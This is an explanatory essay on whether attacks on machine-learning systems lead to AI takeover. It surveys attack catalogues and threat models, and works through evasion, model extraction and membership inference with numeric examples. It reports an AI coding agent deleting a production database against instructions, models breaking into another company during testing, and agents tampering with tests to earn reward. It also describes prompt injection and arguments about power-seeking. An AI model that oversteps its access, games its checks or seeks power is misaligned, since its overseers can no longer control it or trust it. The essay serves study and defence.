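# AI takeover and attacks on machine-learning systems: does one lead to the other?

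## What "AI takeover" and "AI security" mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain and keep decisive power over human affairs against the will of the people affected. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Writers on AI risk disagree about how closely the two are related. Some present security weaknesses in AI systems as steps towards a takeover. Others regard them as ordinary security problems and see talk of doomsday as a distraction.

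An attack on a machine-learning system can succeed without giving any AI system power. For example, a bank's fraud detector may be a model that scores each card payment, with the bank blocking payments that score high. A thief who works out what affects the score can change the amount, the time of day or the merchant until the score is low enough for the payment to go through. The bank loses money, perhaps a lot of it, but the detector can still only produce scores. In a takeover, AI systems would end up with power that people could not take back.

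In *Safeguarding AI*, an R Street Institute primer for policymakers, Mumtaz Fatima firmly separates attacks on machine-learning systems from AI takeover. Fatima lists fraud detection, medical diagnosis and financial forecasting among the everyday applications that attackers could manipulate, and tells policymakers not to conflate such attacks with "speculative, science fiction-esque notions like uncontrolled superintelligence". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.) Fatima considers poisoned and biased models, data breaches and vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems more realistic threats. The R Street Institute (2025) describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonprofit research organisation that promotes free markets, and the primer ends by warning that excessive precaution would hinder innovation. Fatima is plainly right about the fraud detector. Whether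 the argument applies to other AI systems depends on what they can do, and none of the systems in the primer's examples acts by itself.

### Models, agents and misalignment

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A program sets the weights automatically during training. It feeds the model an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with a very large number of examples. The fraud detector's examples are past payments labeled honest or fraudulent. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, trains on stretches of text by predicting what comes next. Developers then train the language model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that turn out to be correct.

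After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and using the model means computing an output from an input. An attacker can tamper with the training data, which changes the weights, or with the input, which changes the output but not the weights. The thief at the bank tampers with the input. An attacker can also steal the weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission.

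A model by itself only produces output. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools through ordinary software. The model outputs a command, such as a line of code to run or a web page to open. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop continues, possibly for many steps, without a person approving each one. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's, because an agent with access to a database may delete it when a chatbot could only wrongly suggest doing so.

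Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It can arise without an attacker. For example, if training rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to tamper with the tests, because that earns the reward too. The fooled fraud detector is still estimating fraud, though badly, so it is not misaligned in this sense.

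### Takeover and loss of control

Laws and company policies tend to use the phrase "loss of control", which is much looser than "takeover". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who called loss of control "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the phrase covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. A workable definition is that an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Loss of control in this sense can last a few minutes and affect a single company.

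An AI takeover would almost always involve a loss of control, but most losses of control fall far short of a takeover. For a takeover to occur, AI systems must gain decisive power over human affairs at large, against the will of the people affected, and keep it when people try to take it back.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for AI that operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one of the Playbook's examples, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database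 after explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the Singapore wording does not, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues therefore sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call the mildest degree "deviation", which is harm that is relatively easy to contain and stays below about $1.4 billion. They adapted that figure from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control causes maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost, and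 four of those ended in extinction.

The scheme is useful for small cases but lacks a category for takeover. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. A takeover in which people survive but AI systems hold the decisive power has no obvious place among their three degrees.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Such a system might be merely erratic, or it might be power-seeking, meaning that it gathers resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They examined the power-seeking kind, which is the only one that leads towards takeover. After grading 19 studies, they judged loss of control "weakly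 plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025, so it provides little information about the agents of late 2026.

Uuk and colleagues also distinguish control from alignment. A system that robustly pursues its developers' goals will stay controllable, but a misaligned system can also be controlled if the restraints around it are strong enough. Many of those restraints (limits on access, monitoring, sealed test environments) are security measures, so their failure can matter even without an attack.

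People can also lose control gradually. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they can lose degrees of control to AI systems far below superintelligence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists several meanings of "loss of control". One is "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its controllers, which is close to takeover. Another is passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This is harder to classify because people who willingly hand over decisions are not losing power against their will, at least until they try to take it back and can't.

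### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. For example, a self-driving car has a safety problem if it misreads the road in a sudden downpour, and a security problem if a hacker can disable its brakes remotely.

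Their main illustration comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message m, which noise on the line may garble. To help Bob detect this, she also sends a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message using a public formula. Bob receives a message m′, calculates CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

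Now suppose that an enemy, Eve, alters the message on purpose. Eve knows the checksum formula, so she calculates a new checksum for her altered message and sends both to Bob. The checksum matches the message, so Bob suspects nothing. To detect Eve's change, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k shared only with Bob. Without k, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her altered message. Random noise and deliberate tampering both leave Bob with a wrong message, but a tool that works against noise fails against someone who can work around it.

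Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives and existential threats as safety problems, and poisoned training data, stolen models and manipulated inputs as security problems. This seems to favour Fatima, since it puts takeover and adversarial attack in different fields. But Lin and colleagues also hold that each kind of failure can cause the other. For example, an attacker who hijacks a car can make it crash, and propagandists can exploit a model with a predictable bias. They add that emergency shutdown mechanisms are safety devices that themselves need protection from tampering. If a takeover could succeed only after the off switch had stopped working, the switch's insecurity would matter a great deal, no matter who had disabled it or why.

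The division by intent works well when the attackers are people, such as the hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders Lin and colleagues have in mind. It works less well when an AI system breaks into a computer unasked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test did this to another company in July 2026. For the developer, such an event is an unintended failure and therefore a matter of safety, but the target company's security staff have to respond as they would to any other intrusion.

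The message example has the same limitation. A checksum is enough only if faults do not adapt, but a capable agent with an unintended goal may try another way in when the first one is blocked. This matters to the defender whether or not the system has intentions in the human sense. The cause is then a safety problem, but much of the defence has to come from security.

Official documents draw the line in different places. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that use hostile data, as well as models with deliberately planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger). It also covers uncompromised models that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability through their own behaviour, for instance by pursuing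 misaligned objectives. NIST therefore counts as a security risk something that Lin and colleagues count as a safety risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code requires providers to assess loss of control and cyber offence as separate risks. An AI system that hacks without being asked seems to belong under both.

### Attacks on, with and by AI systems

Asking what part the AI system played clears up much of the confusion. In an attack on an AI system, the system is the target, like the fraud detector. In an attack with an AI system, a person uses the system as a tool, as when a criminal has a model write malware. In an attack by an AI system, the system intrudes as part of pursuing some task, without any person telling it to intrude.

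The cases can overlap. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them and steals from its user's email. This begins as an attack on the agent and becomes an attack with it. It is not an attack by the agent, however autonomous the theft may look in the logs, because the goal came from a person outside. An investigator may see much the same commands either way and has to find out whether the goal came from the agent or from someone else.

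"AI security" does not always cover all of this. In its notice, NIST asks for comments on both hijacked and misaligned agents but excludes people's misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

Attacks by, with and on AI systems bear very differently on takeover. In an attack by an AI system, the system obtains access that people did not mean it to have, which is what a takeover would consist of on a larger scale. When a person attacks with an AI system, any power gained goes to that person, and seizing a whole country this way would be a human coup. An attack on an AI system bears on takeover only in some cases, such as when it removes a restraint from a system that can do much more than produce a score.

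### Two questions

The dispute between Fatima and those who see security failures as steps towards an AI takeover mixes two questions. The causal question is whether these failures make a takeover more likely. The descriptive question is whether "takeover" describes the failures and their effects well.

Whether a failure contributes to takeover depends on the failure. It is an enabling condition if some route to takeover would be impossible without it. It is an amplifier if it makes a route more likely but the route is possible without it. It is only a warning sign if it reveals a danger without adding to it. A failure might also be unrelated to takeover, as the trick on the fraud detector almost certainly is.

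The descriptive question is what the failures mostly lead to. Smoking in bed raises the chance of a house fire, yet "fire hazard" is a poor description of cigarettes, which mostly harm people's health. Prompt injection could likewise make a takeover somewhat likelier while nearly all of its victims lose data or money. The answer to the causal question can therefore be yes while the answer to the descriptive one is no. Fatima's advice not to conflate the two subjects is sound as a point about description, and would be even if some attacks did make a takeover likelier. Calling uncontrolled superintelligence science fiction is a claim about what could happen, which needs separate evidence.

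## Which attacks security frameworks list, and how often they happen

How well "takeover" describes attacks on AI systems depends on what the attacks are and how often they happen. Three organisations publish widely used catalogues. NIST's taxonomy defines classes of attack and gives them standard names. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a database of attackers' methods. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks developers should deal with first.

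### How NIST sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks by five properties. The first is whether the system is predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to its input, as the fraud detector does, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The second is whether the attacker interferes during training or after deployment.

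Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts confidential information about the model or its training data. Generative AI is also open to misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

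The last two properties are the attacker's access and knowledge. Some attackers control part of the training data, the model's weights or its source code, while others can only send the model inputs and read the outputs. The attacker knows everything about the system in a white-box attack, little or nothing about its inner workings in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and use white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. The thief at the bank makes a black-box attack on the integrity of a deployed predictive system.

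| Class | Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Changes an input so that the model gives the wrong output |
| Data poisoning | Training | Inserts or alters training examples |
| Model poisoning | Training | Alters the model's weights directly |
| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Plants a pattern in training that later triggers a chosen output |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Sends inputs that make the model slow or expensive to run |
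| Model extraction | Deployment | Learns about the model from its answers, often well enough to copy it |
| Data reconstruction | Deployment | Works out the content of training records |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Property inference | Deployment | Works out general facts about the training data |
| Direct prompting | Deployment | Writes a prompt that gets a generative model past its restrictions |
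| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Places instructions in material that the model will read |

Evasion, extraction and membership inference show how differently these attacks work and how little most of them have to do with power.

### Evading a classifier

A classifier calculates a score from its input and compares the score with a threshold. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

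s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

For a picture, each x is the brightness of one pixel, each w is a weight and b is a constant. Suppose the classifier outputs "stop sign" when s(x) is above zero and "speed limit" when it is below. An attacker wants the classifier to label a picture of a stop sign "speed limit", but must change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε so that people don't notice.

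Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), so the label flips once

ε > s(x) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the picture scores 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 200, so any ε above 1.5/200 = 0.0075 makes the score negative. With ε = 0.01, one per cent of the brightness range, the tiny effects of changing each pixel add up and lower the score by 2, to −0.5. The classifier now outputs "speed limit", though the picture looks the same to a person. With only 100 pixels, weights of the same size and the same starting score, ε would have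 to exceed 0.75, and anyone would see the change.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum but behaves roughly like one for small changes. The attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the error. Goodfellow and colleagues' Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

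Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is given the correct label y. Later attacks take many smaller steps and find smaller changes.

An attacker needs full knowledge of the model to calculate the gradient. Without it, they can estimate which changes help by sending queries, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. They can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the same altered input on the real target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers have also carried out attacks with physical objects, using black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier and printed glasses frames to mislead face recognition systems.

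Spammers, malware writers and fraudsters all evade classifiers in practice. They get what the classifier was meant to stop, such as a delivered message or an approved payment, and harm the people it was protecting. The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. This usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many other defences have failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another group defeated 13 defences.

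Evasion could be relevant to takeover if the classifier were a safeguard on a more capable system, for example if a company relied on it to block an agent's dangerous commands.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker learns how a model works by sending it inputs and examining its outputs. Suppose a company sells fraud checks to shops online. A shop sends two numbers, the payment in hundreds of dollars (x₁) and the number of other payments made with the card in the past hour (x₂), and the service returns a probability of fraud, p. The service uses a logistic model, which calculates a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone who receives p can calculate s, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

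The model has three unknown numbers, so three queries are enough:

| Payment (x₁) | Other payments (x₂) | Probability returned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0180 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0392 | −3.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0759 | −2.5 |

The first row gives b = −4, the second gives w₁ = 0.8, and the third gives w₂ = 1.5, so the attacker now has the whole model. Suppose shops reject payments with a score above zero. Without sending the service anything suspicious, the attacker can calculate that a $400 payment after one other payment will fail (3.2 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.7) but a $300 payment will go through (2.4 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.1).

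An attacker can recover the weights of a logistic model with n inputs by making n + 1 well-chosen queries and solving the resulting equations. This method does not work for a large language model with billions of weights, but an attacker can collect many of its answers and train another model to imitate them. The new model reproduces some of the original's behaviour without recovering its weights.

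Competitors can use extraction to avoid the cost of developing a model, and fraudsters can use it to practise evading a detector in private. Researchers used this second approach against the security company Proofpoint's email filter, training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it to the real filter. The usual harm is lost income for the developer or a filter that catches less. Stealing a fraud detector is unrelated to takeover. Copying a model that can run a capable agent is more serious, because the thief gets a system without its developer's restraints.

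### Inferring who is in the training data

Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model on its patients' records and lets outside doctors query it. An attacker has someone's age and test results and wants to know whether that person was a patient. The attacker enters the details and calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the person's actual outcome. If the model typically gives 0.98 for records it trained on and 0.80 for new ones, the typical losses are about 0.02 and 0.22, and the attacker might guess "patient" whenever the loss is below 0.1.

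Losses vary from person to person, so the guess is often wrong, and an attack that beats chance on average can still reveal little about most individuals. Suppose the rule flags 60% of patients and 40% of everyone else, and the attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were patients. The rule flags 60 patients and 3,960 others, so a flagged person has only a 1.5% chance of having been a patient. A much stricter threshold might flag one patient and one other person. The guess would then be right half the time, but the attack would expose only one of the 100 patients.

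Other privacy attacks recover more. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can reconstruct training records and extract training data from generative models. The people in the data would lose their privacy, and a blackmailer or an unscrupulous insurer might benefit, but learning who attended a clinic does not help an AI system gain or keep power.

### MITRE ATLAS and its maturity labels

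MITRE's ATLAS database (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. For example, an attacker might gain initial access (a tactic) by tampering with a software component that the victim installs (a technique).

In September 2025 MITRE introduced a maturity label, defined in its *Updates* (2025) as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A "demonstrated" technique has worked on a realistic system, for instance in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attackers. A "realized" technique is one that a real attacker has used in an incident.

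The maturity labels address a common complaint about adversarial machine learning, that laboratory results look like everyday threats. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter that sorts techniques by maturity but do not say how many techniques carry each label, and neither did MITRE when it introduced the labels. Such a count would be a poor guide to frequency, because a technique counts as realized after one real incident, so a method that someone tried once can share a label with one that criminals use every day.

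*What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), by the cybersecurity training company EC-Council, reports that ATLAS had 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in August 2026. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which are variants of a technique, because a third-party copy of MITRE's data file for May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS*, has only 101 techniques. If so, the comparable figure for September 2025 is 112 (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques). ATLAS had 33 case studies at that time.

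On this reading the catalogue grew by half in a year, but much of that growth came from people adding entries, so it doesn't show that attacks grew as much. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project, whose members include Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that work with Zenity, a company that secures agents, added 14 agent-focused techniques in a single update. The 57 case studies include red-team demonstrations, according to EC-Council, so not all of them are crimes.

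### The OWASP lists

OWASP publishes one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for agents. Practitioners' votes decided the earlier language-model rankings, but for the 2026 edition OWASP (2026) also used incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

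| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or component from a supplier is unsafe |
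| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with training |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A convincing but wrong output leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The model reveals instructions or other material meant to stay hidden |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws affect the store from which the model retrieves documents |
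| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025. The announcement (OWASP, 2025) highlights attacks that hijack an agent's behaviour, misuse its tools, or abuse its identity and privileges. *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), from Tenable, another security company, describes further entries, including the corruption of an agent's long-term memory, forged messages between agents, and "cascading failures", in which one agent's error spreads to others.

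### Failures without an attacker

The NIST taxonomy leaves out systems that misbehave without being attacked. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause such failures but put them outside the scope of the field. They do list "misaligned outputs" for generative AI, but only as a class of attack. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversaries' methods, so it has a similar limit. Neither catalogue would include the case of the coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions, because nobody attacked the agent.

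An AI takeover would fit OWASP's third risk, excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that excessive agency allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", and only manipulated outputs imply an attacker. Misinformation, another risk on the list, can also come from a model's own errors. OWASP lists both because they cause losses, whether or not the model is misaligned.

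The entry closest to takeover is "rogue agents", the tenth on the agent list, but summaries differ on whether it requires an attacker. Tenable describes rogue agents as compromised agents that show misalignment or act against their original purpose, which suggests that someone has tampered with them. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, a summary on a personal website, describes the entry as loss of control or emergent unsafe behaviour, which can arise without tampering. The OpenAI models that broke into another company during testing in July 2026 would be rogue agents under the second description but perhaps not under the first.

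NIST's 2026 request for comments on agents covers such failures, although its taxonomy does not. The taxonomy and ATLAS would not list attacks by AI systems however many had happened, so they can't show how dangerous AI systems are.

### How common the attacks are

There is far more research on attacks than evidence of their use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a count of more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024, but their account of real-world evasion covers only face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. The malware cases were all demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to real attacks.

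The face recognition cases were real attacks, and nobody needed to calculate a gradient to carry them out. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Later, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

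A phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked uncertain, so the study could have missed the most successful attacks and is better evidence of how phishers work than of how often they succeed.

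Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the average organisation should not accept the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model to counter many adversarial attacks, because an attack is unlikely or because measures outside the model work better. For example, a bank can phone the customer before it approves an unusual payment, which helps even if the thief has evaded the fraud detector. They accept that some organisations do need robust models. Their argument is convincing for classifiers with other checks around them, but it predates the widespread use of agents, which can act before anyone can check.

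OWASP's incident data are newer and cover language models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the top by that measure. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti interprets the low count as a sign that defences are working.

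That may be true, but the count does not show it. The number would also be low if few people attempted the attack, or if victims did not notice or report it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws found in software rather than attacks, and the 6,639 records cannot be converted into a rate without knowing how many applications were exposed. The data are more useful for comparing kinds of failure, and the high ranking of misinformation suggests that ordinary errors cause much of the recorded trouble.

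The experts' vote and the data agree much more closely on excessive agency. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly. This is the strongest evidence in the list that the danger is moving from what models output to what agents do. Interest in agent security has grown accordingly. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent system that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and mapped the methods attackers could use against such systems.

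Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* lists eight major incidents from an OWASP review of early 2026. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. Claw Times is an anonymous site, but MITRE's *Updates* (2026) also records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE put it in ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions, which seems right because the attackers used AI as a tool and got the data themselves.

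## What a takeover would require

No AI system gained any power in the Mexican breach. A takeover would require six conditions. AI systems must be capable enough, their goals must conflict with what people want, and they must have access to the means of acting. They must persist when people try to correct them. Their power must then grow until it is decisive, and the human response must fail.

Suppose a cloud-computing company uses an agent to run its data centres. The agent can plan weeks ahead, find flaws in software and predict how the staff will react. Training has left it with a goal the company did not intend, such as keeping as many machines as possible working on its own tasks. It holds passwords that let it start machines and spend money. When engineers notice odd charges and shut it off, copies on rented machines elsewhere keep running. So far this is a serious loss of control at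 one company. A takeover would require the agent to become too powerful for governments, banks and armies to resist, and the police, rival companies and other AI systems would all have to fail to stop it.

The takeover fails if any step in the chain fails. The coding agent that wiped a company's database had access, but people easily regained control. The OpenAI models that broke into another company went further by obtaining access nobody had given them, but they fell far short of decisive power.

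*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for people to lose control of them with no clear way back. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusion, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Systems would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

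Such judgments go out of date quickly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in April and May how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was a task that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

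### Why many goals might lead to power-seeking

A takeover requires more than capability, because a system that could resist shutdown might never do so. Few developers would deliberately build a system that seeks power over people. The usual argument for expecting one anyway is that power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits its best-known statements to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. For example, an agent cannot fetch coffee once it has been shut down, and if someone gives it a different goal, the original one will probably go unmet. Money, information and computing power also help with most projects. An agent might therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

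In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is roughly the future reward per step that an agent can expect when nobody knows yet what it will value.

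For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 0.5. An agent in a corridor with three rooms can enter the best room and stay there. The highest of three random numbers averages 0.75, so the corridor gives more power. The agent can end up in four places, counting shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent (one with γ close to 1) would therefore avoid shutdown under three quarters of the possible reward functions.

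Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorem nor the informal argument shows that AI agents would take over. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, and it is a much stronger claim that they would pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help most people, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for takeover has to show that AI agents would lack such scruples, or that some other goal would outweigh them.

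Thorstad also attacks the counting in the theorem. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with seven harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With seven of these states and only three rooms, seven tenths of reward functions favour counting sheep. If the theorem predicted real behaviour, this trick would make most agents safe. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the seven states are much alike and value them similarly. That is reasonable, but it means that we can infer little from the number of states about whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

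Dmitri Gallow raises a related objection from decision theory. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but that people should give no better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival.

These objections defeat the claim that power-seeking follows from mathematics alone. They do not settle which goals training will produce, since training does not select goals at random. Thorstad is optimistic about those goals because language models understand human values fairly well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model may recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it and still do something harmful during a long task, as the coding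 agent did when it wiped the database. Thorstad's stronger point is that the known examples of misdirected goals are minor. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the argument. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a factory is more useful to an agent that wants to make paperclips, and a newspaper to one that wants to change opinions. But an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so it would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted. The argument therefore predicts little about weak agents and more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, a security failure that puts more power within an agent's reach could give it stronger reasons to seek power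 as well as more means of doing so. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe, and is unsure whether alignment will be difficult.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a similar chain of premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

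| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
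| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result for all six premises to 5%. The sixth premise is a judgment about how bad a takeover would be, so the first five give a 5.4% probability of takeover alone.

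These were one person's guesses in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. His original central estimate had varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

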